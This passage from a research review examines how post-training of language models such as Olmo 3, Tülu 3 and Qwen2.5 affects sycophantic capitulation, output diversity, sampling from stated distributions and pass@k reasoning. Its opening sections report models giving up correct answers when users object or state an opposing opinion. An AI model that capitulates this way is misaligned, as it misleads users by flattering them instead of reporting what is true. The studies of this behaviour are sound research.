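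The opposing opinion raised the flip rate by a further 0.24. This effect had grown to 0.59 by 2,000 steps into midtraining, when instruction data had entered the training mix, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. Most of Olmo 3's capitulation on this test therefore arose before post-training. Midtraining also changed many other things, so Huang and Cai do not claim that the instruction data caused the rise. They measured the effect with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension test in the chat template. Deference to an opinion stated before any verdict stayed about level over the same period.

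The pattern differed in other lineages. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint, and 53 checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining showed no lasting trend. Apertus v1 8B had an effect of only 0.10 as a base, which rose to 0.27 with SFT and 0.30 in the final model. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base to final was 0.11, much smaller than the jump during Olmo 3's midtraining. The effect increased in some lineages and decreased in others, so any general statement about the direction of post-training's effect is unsafe.

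Post-training had a much more consistent effect on which questions a model yields to. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from earlier checkpoints. After accounting for answers given without pressure, they found that using the base removed a median of only 3% of the remaining error, and at most 31% in any lineage. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% and the DPO checkpoint 92%, so preference tuning did much to determine which questions that model yields to. For Olmo 3 Think, the SFT checkpoint already removed 89%. The exceptions were the models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base, for which the base was a much better predictor.

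Two models tuned from the same base can differ widely. On the account of the peanut cookies, the opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of reversing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's only from 49% to 60%.

### Preference pairs that nobody chose for flattery

Blank, Ying and colleagues provide the best evidence that preference tuning can make models capitulate, because they changed the training pairs and retrained the models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they tested checkpoints on 1,000 MMLU questions that every checkpoint had answered correctly. They challenged these answers with eleven objections that named no other answer, such as "Are you sure?", and six that named a wrong letter. The table shows how often the models then gave up the correct answer.

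| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B, no answer named | Olmo 3 7B, wrong letter named | Tülu 3 8B, no answer named | Tülu 3 8B, wrong letter named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Final | 33.0% | 94.5% | 5.3% | 65.7% |

DPO more than doubled how often Olmo 3 capitulated to objections that named no answer. It did not do so for objections that named one, because the SFT checkpoint already gave in to those almost every time. This helps explain why Yang and colleagues found an increase of only 3.3 points on SycEval, where the user always names a wrong answer. On both studies' main measures, DPO raised capitulation in Olmo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues did not test base models, so the increase they found after SFT is compatible with Huang and Cai's finding that Olmo 3 Instruct capitulates less than its base.

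The difference between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 probably comes from their preference pairs. For about half of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers used Qwen3-32B to write the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones, expecting the model to learn from the difference in quality. On objections that name no answer, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Tuning Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on these pairs alone raised the rate at which it gave in from 12.5% to 38.1%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%, but the swap also damaged the model, cutting its MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%.

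The more often the model that wrote the preferred answers capitulated, relative to the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more the trained model capitulated (a correlation of 0.83 across 15 pairs of answer-writing models). The result also held for Tülu 3. The researchers started from its SFT checkpoint and kept its own prompts, but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. DPO on this data raised capitulation from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas the official DPO training had lowered it to 7.0%. Preference tuning can therefore raise or lower capitulation in the same model, depending on which models wrote the answers.

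SFT on the preferred answers raised Olmo 3's rate only to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. The contrast between the answers therefore seems to matter more than the preferred answers themselves.

Olmo 3's preference pairs do not visibly reward agreement. Only 4% of them involve a conversation of several turns, and a search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for capitulation did not reduce it. These results count against the explanation that Olmo 3 learned to agree from examples of agreement. They do not refute Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the reward that training produces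 for each answer. That reward can favour agreement even if the training examples do not.

The name "preference tuning" is misleading here, because no person had preferred a flattering answer in the pairs from the two Qwen models. The developers' choice of which models wrote the answers was enough to increase capitulation. Blank and colleagues recommend using models that capitulate about equally often, or letting a judge choose between answers from many models. Using a judge reduced the problem in their tests but did not remove it. Training on only the judged half of Olmo 3's pairs still raised capitulation from 12.5% to 21.1%.

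## Diversity of outputs

Studies of post-training use the word "diversity" for at least four properties, and post-training can reduce one while increasing another. For example, a chatbot given the same request for gift ideas ten times might word each reply differently but recommend a watch every time.

- **Variety of wording** is how much the outputs differ as text. Karouzos and colleagues count the distinct token sequences in all the outputs for a prompt and divide by the number that random draws would produce in text of the same length:

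  U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^N))

Here N is the total number of sequences, U is the number of distinct ones and V is the size of the vocabulary. The reported score is the average over sequence lengths of one to five tokens. With V = 100,000 and N = 5,000, the expected number of distinct sequences is about 4,877, so 2,000 distinct sequences score 0.41.

- **Semantic diversity** is variety of meaning. Software turns each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and the measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between every two vectors. Outputs with the same meaning score near 0, and unrelated ones score near 1.

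- **Variety among good answers** applies the same calculation after removing wrong or poor outputs.

- **Faithful sampling** is how closely repeated outputs follow a distribution that the prompt asks for. The measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, where p_i is the requested share of option i and q_i is the share the model produced. A model that always answers "heads" when asked to flip a fair coin scores 0.5, and a perfect sampler scores 0.

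### Meaning and wording in Olmo 3

In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs both for a single prompt and across different prompts, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

Karouzos and colleagues tracked output diversity throughout post-training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. For the reasoning models, they compared only the final answers, leaving out the written reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

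| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct lost similar amounts of diversity overall but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SFT data. Two models generated all of Think's SFT answers, and training on them left little diversity for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT data was more varied and left more.

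These averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 39 points in SFT, regained 21 in DPO and then lost 37 in reinforcement learning. A study of that task alone would have attributed about equal losses to SFT and reinforcement learning, and found that DPO reversed about half of SFT's loss.

The high figure for RL-Zero is an average over six models, which mostly changed little from the base in other ways too. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A language model rated their stories no better than the base's. RL-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning can leave diversity almost intact, but not that it can do so while improving a model as much as the full recipe does. One longer-trained variant comes closer to showing this, because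 its accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 2% to 67% while its semantic diversity there rose slightly.

Variety of wording changed in the opposite direction on most tasks.

| Task | Meaning: base | Think | Instruct | Wording: base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Contested questions | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
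| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In both final models, variety of wording rose on ten tasks and fell on five: one set of summaries, two of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. Some of the rise may be misleading, because base models tend to repeat themselves and the researchers let each output run to 32,768 tokens. A reply that repeats one paragraph many times contains few distinct sequences for its length. A tuned model can therefore score higher just by not repeating itself, even if its 16 replies resemble each other more than the base model's do.

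Another measure uses a classifier to test whether one output implies or contradicts another. It gives 0 when the outputs imply each other, 1 when they are neutral and more than 1 when they contradict each other. Across the 12 tasks without code, the average fell only from 1.03 for the base model to 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct. On contested questions, Think's replies scored 1.04, so they still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, although they had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's replies reflect several points of view or are inconsistent.

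### Answers without the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might push all 16 attempts towards the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the weights.

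The claim that suppressing reasoning never restores diversity is too strong. The published figures support it for 12 of the 15 tasks, where semantic diversity averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the three summarisation tasks, however, suppressing the reasoning raised the average from 0.115 to 0.237, about halfway back to the base model's 0.361. Some of the recovered variety may come from poor summaries, because the summaries also got worse. On one of the three tasks, the judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without.

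### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less diverse, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks that software can mark and measured semantic diversity over all outputs, then over only the correct ones. If diversity falls as far among the correct outputs as it does overall, the correct answers have become more alike, whereas no fall among them would mean that post-training has only removed errors.

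The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the fall in diversity among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | True narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
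| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary is similar, except that it puts true narrowing on MBPP at 38%. By this calculation, 38% is the share due to removed errors, so the summary may have the two shares reversed. A measure of program structure also suggests that the narrowing on MBPP is real. The average structural difference between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

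The 10% for HumanEval is much less reliable than the other figures. Measuring variety among correct outputs requires at least two correct outputs for the same problem. In 16 attempts, the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems at least once, while Instruct solved 98%. The base model's figure therefore comes from a few problems that were easy for it, and easy problems may have fewer different solutions. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove this difference between the problem sets.

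### How a tuned model can offer more variety

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that preference-tuned models were more diverse when only high-quality outputs were counted. Both results can hold for the same pair of models. If each model writes 16 stories, for example, the tuned model's stories could have fewer distinct plots overall but more distinct plots among the good ones.

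| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Different plots among all 16 stories | 13 | 6 |
| Good stories | 3 | 15 |
| Different plots among the good stories | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs of good stories with different plots | 3 of 3 (100%) | 90 of 105 (86%) |

The tuned model produces fewer than half as many different plots overall as the base model. But its good stories have five different plots, while the base model's have only three. Two good stories from the tuned model are also more likely to share a plot than two from the base model. The number of different plots among the good stories matters to someone who will read all 16. The share of pairs of good stories with different plots is better evidence of whether post-training narrowed the range of good stories, since it does not rise merely because more of the stories are good.

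The count also depends on the number of samples. The base model's 3 good stories in 16 would become about 19 in 100, and if many of those had new plots, the base model could overtake the tuned one. It can also overtake the tuned model when researchers count the problems each model solves in many attempts.

Base models can combine high diversity with very low quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each of a set of open-ended user prompts. The Llama 3 8B base model's replies fell into an average of 8.1 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.6 for the tuned version. A reward model gave the base model's replies an average score of 1.3, compared with 7.6 for the tuned model's. Some of the base model's groups may therefore consist of replies that nobody would want.

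Wang and colleagues also built a system that switches between the base and tuned models word by word, using the base model where several continuations are plausible and the tuned model for punctuation or function words. The best version improved diversity and quality together by 21.3% over the strongest earlier methods that need no further training. Users are therefore not limited to the balance of diversity and quality that either model offers alone, though running two models takes more computation.

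### What changing the temperature does

Karouzos and colleagues reran the Olmo 3 base with its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0, to check whether sampling at 0.6 had hidden some of its variety. Its average semantic diversity rose from 0.32 to 0.37, which slightly widened the gap to the tuned models, so the choice of 0.6 did not create it.

This check probably understates the effect of raising the temperature, because the recommended settings also reduce top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which makes the output less varied. It also cannot show how much of the lost variety a higher temperature would restore, because Karouzos and colleagues did not rerun the tuned models. They cite Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), who concluded in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that changing the temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. One would expect this if post-training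 does more than sharpen the base model's probabilities.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the effects of temperature and tuning on the same scale, using entropy and log loss. Entropy is the average of −log p over text that the model writes, and log loss is the same average over text that people wrote. A model has a low log loss only if it gives reasonable probability to the whole range of things people write, so the researchers treat a rise in log loss as a loss of diversity. They call a model entropy calibrated when the two averages are equal.

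Suppose people continue a text with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A model that matches these shares is calibrated, but a sharpened version of it is not.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.72, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |

Sharpening makes the output more predictable but makes the model worse at predicting what people write, because the sharpened model gives too little probability to B and C.

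Cao and colleagues found that base models generate text with too much entropy. They had models from four families continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text kept rising. This is likely because a model occasionally writes something odd and then continues from it, which makes the later text odder still. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text, but they were better on code.

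Some of a base model's variety is a fault, so a tuned model improves by losing it. Comparing the two models is a good way to find what post-training changed, but the base model's diversity is a poor standard for how diverse outputs should be.

Lowering the temperature of the base models in steps from 1.0 to 0.8 reduced their entropy and raised their log loss. Instruction tuning did the same, and left the largest models with too little entropy. Both therefore make long texts more coherent but reduce how much of the range of human writing the models cover. A given reduction in temperature had a similar effect at every model size, while the effect of tuning varied with size in ways that differed between model families.

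The rise in log loss after tuning may come from a shift in the model's style, and its own answers may still be varied. The test text consists of encyclopedia articles, stories and programs written by people, while a tuned model has learned to write as an assistant. The trade-off may also be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a procedure can calibrate entropy without raising log loss. The procedure lowers the probability of tokens that would lead to very unpredictable text. It is not yet practical because it needs a separately trained predictor for every candidate token at every position.

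### Sampling from a stated distribution

When a prompt asks a model to draw from a stated distribution, the correct spread of outputs is known, whereas nobody can say exactly how varied a set of stories should be. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used five such prompts: a number from 1 to 5 with equal chances, a fair coin, a choice with a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options. The researchers asked each model for one draw at a time, 200 times per prompt, at a temperature of 1. They measured the total variation distance between the draws and the stated distribution, and averaged it over the five prompts.

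A perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.04, because 200 draws never match the target exactly. A model that always chose the most likely option would have an error of 0.54. The error of OLMo 2 7B grew at each stage of post-training.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

Average error also rose from base to tuned model in three other families: from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. On all five requests, the tuned Qwen model got exactly the score that a model would get by always repeating a most likely option.

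The base models also sampled inaccurately, with errors of 0.30 or more for all three on both uneven five-option distributions. Post-training did not always increase the error. On the 70/30 choice, it reduced the Llama model's error from 0.15 to 0.02. The evidence supports the claim that post-training usually worsens an existing weakness, but not that it creates the weakness.

Additional training alone does not explain the change. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base on a large amount of additional text, mostly without instructions, and its error of 0.17 was slightly lower than the base's. The OLMo 2 results cannot show each method's separate contribution, because each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one.

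The base models received three worked examples in the prompt, while the tuned models received none and used their chat templates. This could have produced part of the gap, so the researchers ran another test in which every model received the same prompt with examples. They added a fraction of the difference between the base and tuned models' weights to the base model.

| Share of the weight change added | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to Instruct |
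|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error rose with the size of the change even though the prompt stayed the same, which is good evidence that the weights cause most of it. OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint had almost the same error with the base-style prompt (0.317) as with the chat template (0.321). For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.459 with the base-style prompt and 0.540 with the chat template, so the prompt format accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the base and tuned models.

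The researchers did not try other temperatures on the OLMo 2 checkpoints, but their results for GPT-4o suggest that a higher temperature would help little once a model assigns nearly all the probability to one option. When they asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 choice, it favored the more likely option by 14.75 in log-odds. Producing the requested split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. At 2, the other option would still appear only about once in 1,600 draws. Stating the split in the prompt widened the gap, which was only 6.5 without it.

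On 13 opinion-survey questions, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the average error only from 0.479 to 0.463. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* reports a similar limit for twelve tuned models asked to draw numbers from named distributions. No temperature gave them both valid numbers and as good a fit to the distribution as further training did.

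That further training is itself post-training. The researchers trained the models on numbers drawn from 24 kinds of distribution, and the typical error on new distributions fell by 50–75%. Eight of the twelve models also gave more varied answers to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city. Gemma 3 27B's share of unique answers rose from 6% to as much as 40%.

Alongside these gains, accuracy on school mathematics fell substantially in many of the models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but they were less useful overall. Still, the experiment shows that post-training can widen or narrow the range of a model's outputs, depending on what the model is trained to do.

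### Asking for one answer or for many

The prompt can also change how diverse a tuned model appears. *The Price of Format*, by Yun and colleagues, found that chat templates make the output of tuned models less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues did not compare the tuned Olmo 3 models with and without a template, so the template may have caused some of those models' loss of diversity. Their test with reasoning suppressed does not settle this, because it changed only the reasoning section.

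Asking for many answers at once can have a much larger effect than removing a template. In the study of stated distributions, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.52 when asked for one draw at a time. Telling it about its bias, giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step never brought the average error below 0.43. When the researchers asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probability of each option, the error fell to 0.03.

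When asked for a list of 20 random draws, the model apparently composes a suitable list as a whole rather than sampling 20 times. It wrote the items in almost the same order in every list, and for a fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. Such lists are fine for someone who needs the right proportions, but not for someone who needs unpredictable draws.

The Llama 3.1 base could also write suitable lists, with errors between 0.01 and 0.17, and its tuned version did about as well or better. Post-training had therefore preserved the model's ability to reproduce the distributions in lists, while making single draws less faithful to them. A comparison based only on single answers would not show that this ability remained.

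The same approach works when the prompt does not state the distribution. The researchers asked GPT-4o to answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people and compared the answers with those of real Americans. The average error was 0.46, but it fell to 0.22 when they instead asked once for the share of people who would choose each option. *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues' method, which also asks for answers with probabilities, had an average error of 0.23.

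For uses that need a separate answer from each simulated person, the researchers varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only the spacing, punctuation or opening words had almost no effect. Rewording also made open-ended answers more varied in most of their tests on four smaller tuned models, and helped most where the original wording had produced the least variety. A study that repeats one wording many times can therefore make a tuned model look less varied than it would be in use, where people phrase the same request differently.

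## Reasoning ability in one attempt and in many

Researchers measure reasoning ability both by accuracy in a single attempt and by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They use both because a model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts is able to solve it, but is little help to someone who asks once. More varied attempts increase semantic diversity whether or not they are correct, but they raise pass@k only if the variety leads to a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises single-attempt accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether it raises or lowers pass@k when k is large.

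### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k attempts at each problem and checking for a success gives a noisy result. The standard method draws n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. The researcher averages the result over all problems. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. Using the observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives an estimate that is too low on average.

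Suppose a base model and its tuned version each make 200 attempts at an easy problem and a hard one.

| Problem | Correct: base | Correct: tuned | pass@1: base | pass@1: tuned | pass@100: base | pass@100: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 160 | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 4 | 0 | 2% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Average | | | 16% | 40% | 97% | 50% |

The tuned model is far ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with six. The base model's lead at k = 100 depends on four successes in 200 attempts at the hard problem. With only one success, its pass@100 on that problem would have been 50%.

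### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained directly from them by RLVR, using six mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

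The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but gives it no new ability to reason. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while the RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation, here meaning SFT on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve, so the supposed limit applies to RLVR and not to all post-training.

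Their controlled experiments are less one-sided than this conclusion. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. At k = 256, all six trained versions scored slightly higher (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). Longer training with one of the algorithms, GRPO, reversed this result. The training problems and the first test set below both come from the Omni-MATH collection.

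| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems | pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 fell on both test sets. Whether the base model outperforms the tuned model on MATH-500 therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

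### How certain the crossover is

Many reported crossovers may be too small to distinguish from chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (2026) tested nine public RLVR checkpoints against their base models on the same problems. It counted a crossover only if the data showed that the RL-trained model led at small k and trailed at larger k, after allowing for the many values of k compared. One checkpoint narrowly met this standard, before any correction for testing nine checkpoints. The other crossovers may still be real, because a strict test can miss small effects.

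Such results are easy to overinterpret. *What Broke & Why* claims "decisive" evidence that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, but the drop in pass@64 it reports, from 0.667 to 0.633 on 30 problems, is a difference of one problem.

The limit on answer length can also create, hide or reverse a crossover. If 8,000 tokens are enough for one model's solutions but cut off many of the other's, the second model loses attempts that it might have completed correctly. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* found that RLVR improved performance on hard problems on average. It attributed the remaining losses to the RL-trained model repeatedly returning the same wrong answer, which happened on 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved. The RL-trained model often still failed on these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a solution to continue from.

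### Lucky guesses and temperature

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K's school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that looked guessable, the base model had valid solutions for five of six problems and the RL-trained model for four of six.

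These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but they cover few problems. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites opposing work by Wen and colleagues, in which the RL-trained model stayed ahead once a verifier had filtered out lucky answers. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found crossovers there too. But the starting models in those tests were already post-trained, so the results aren't evidence about true base models.

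The lower randomness of RL-trained models explains only part of their disadvantage at large k. In Yue and colleagues' matched-entropy test, the RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested an RL-trained Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems and found a pass@256 of 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. A hybrid reached 67.5% by sampling from the base model wherever the two models agreed on the next token and taking the RL-trained model's top choice wherever they disagreed. This suggests that RLVR improves relatively few token choices, and that the base model's variety is worth keeping for the rest.

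The choice of temperatures can also determine which model appears to solve more problems. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Qwen3-4B never caught up with its RL-trained descendant, Polaris-4B-Preview, when sampled at one temperature. When the researchers pooled Qwen3-4B's attempts from several temperatures, each model solved 27 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. But Polaris ran only at temperature 1.4, so pooling gave Qwen3-4B an advantage. Qwen3-4B was also already post-trained, so the comparison does not test a base model.

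### Problems the base model could not solve

Better evidence about new abilities comes from problems that the base model fails every time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during RLVR. But selecting problems this way exaggerates the gain. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model would also solve a few of the selected problems in a second round of attempts.

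The same paper's training experiment avoids this weakness. Training only on the hardest problems, which the model had failed in all eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the decline was larger the easier the problems were. This fits the results of Yue and colleagues, whose model kept improving on its training problems while its pass@256 fell. It also helps reconcile those results with earlier work, cited in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), in which longer and carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

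Training length alone can also affect the result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mostly taught a model the answer format. After progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with a lenient grader. The researchers consider this a modest gain in reasoning, but the gain is in accuracy, not pass@k at large k, so it could still come from the model using an existing ability more reliably.

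*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new combined skills by making each small step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model can do each one but gets it right only 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even in 256 attempts (its pass@256 is about 1%). If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem in 36% of attempts.

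The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so every solution is trivially "already in the base model", and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce one. Their claim is falsifiable because it concerns a realistic number of attempts. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RLVR improves the selection of solutions on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

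That consensus is not universal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the changes in pass@k to a shift in how often the model uses each of its existing strategies. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that RLVR changed a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Overall, the evidence supports the view that short, standard training runs mainly sharpen abilities a model already has, but not the view that reinforcement learning in general can do no more than this. Most of the tested models are small, and the choice of training problems can change the result.

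### The prompt behind the base score

RLVR's single-attempt gain depends heavily on how well researchers prompt the base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math base models the same problems in four formats, always with greedy decoding. The table shows the models' scores on MATH-500.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
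| DeepSeek's R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

A researcher who starts from the Qwen template could credit RLVR with 18 points that the 7-billion-parameter model would have gained just from removing the template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make them resemble SFT models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly traces Qwen2.5's instruction-following to synthetic data in its pretraining. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered questions more often with a suitable template than without one.

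A bad prompt matters less when a model gets many attempts, because only one of them has to be well formatted and correct. Using the prompt from RL training, Yue and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved only 34.5% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, but 96.2% in 256 attempts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.6% for the same model in one attempt under a different test setup.

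### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that RLVR can work even with meaningless rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using either the usual correctness check or another rule to assign rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and correct rewards added 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points, rewarding answers at random added 21.4, and rewarding any answer in the requested box added 13.8. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse.

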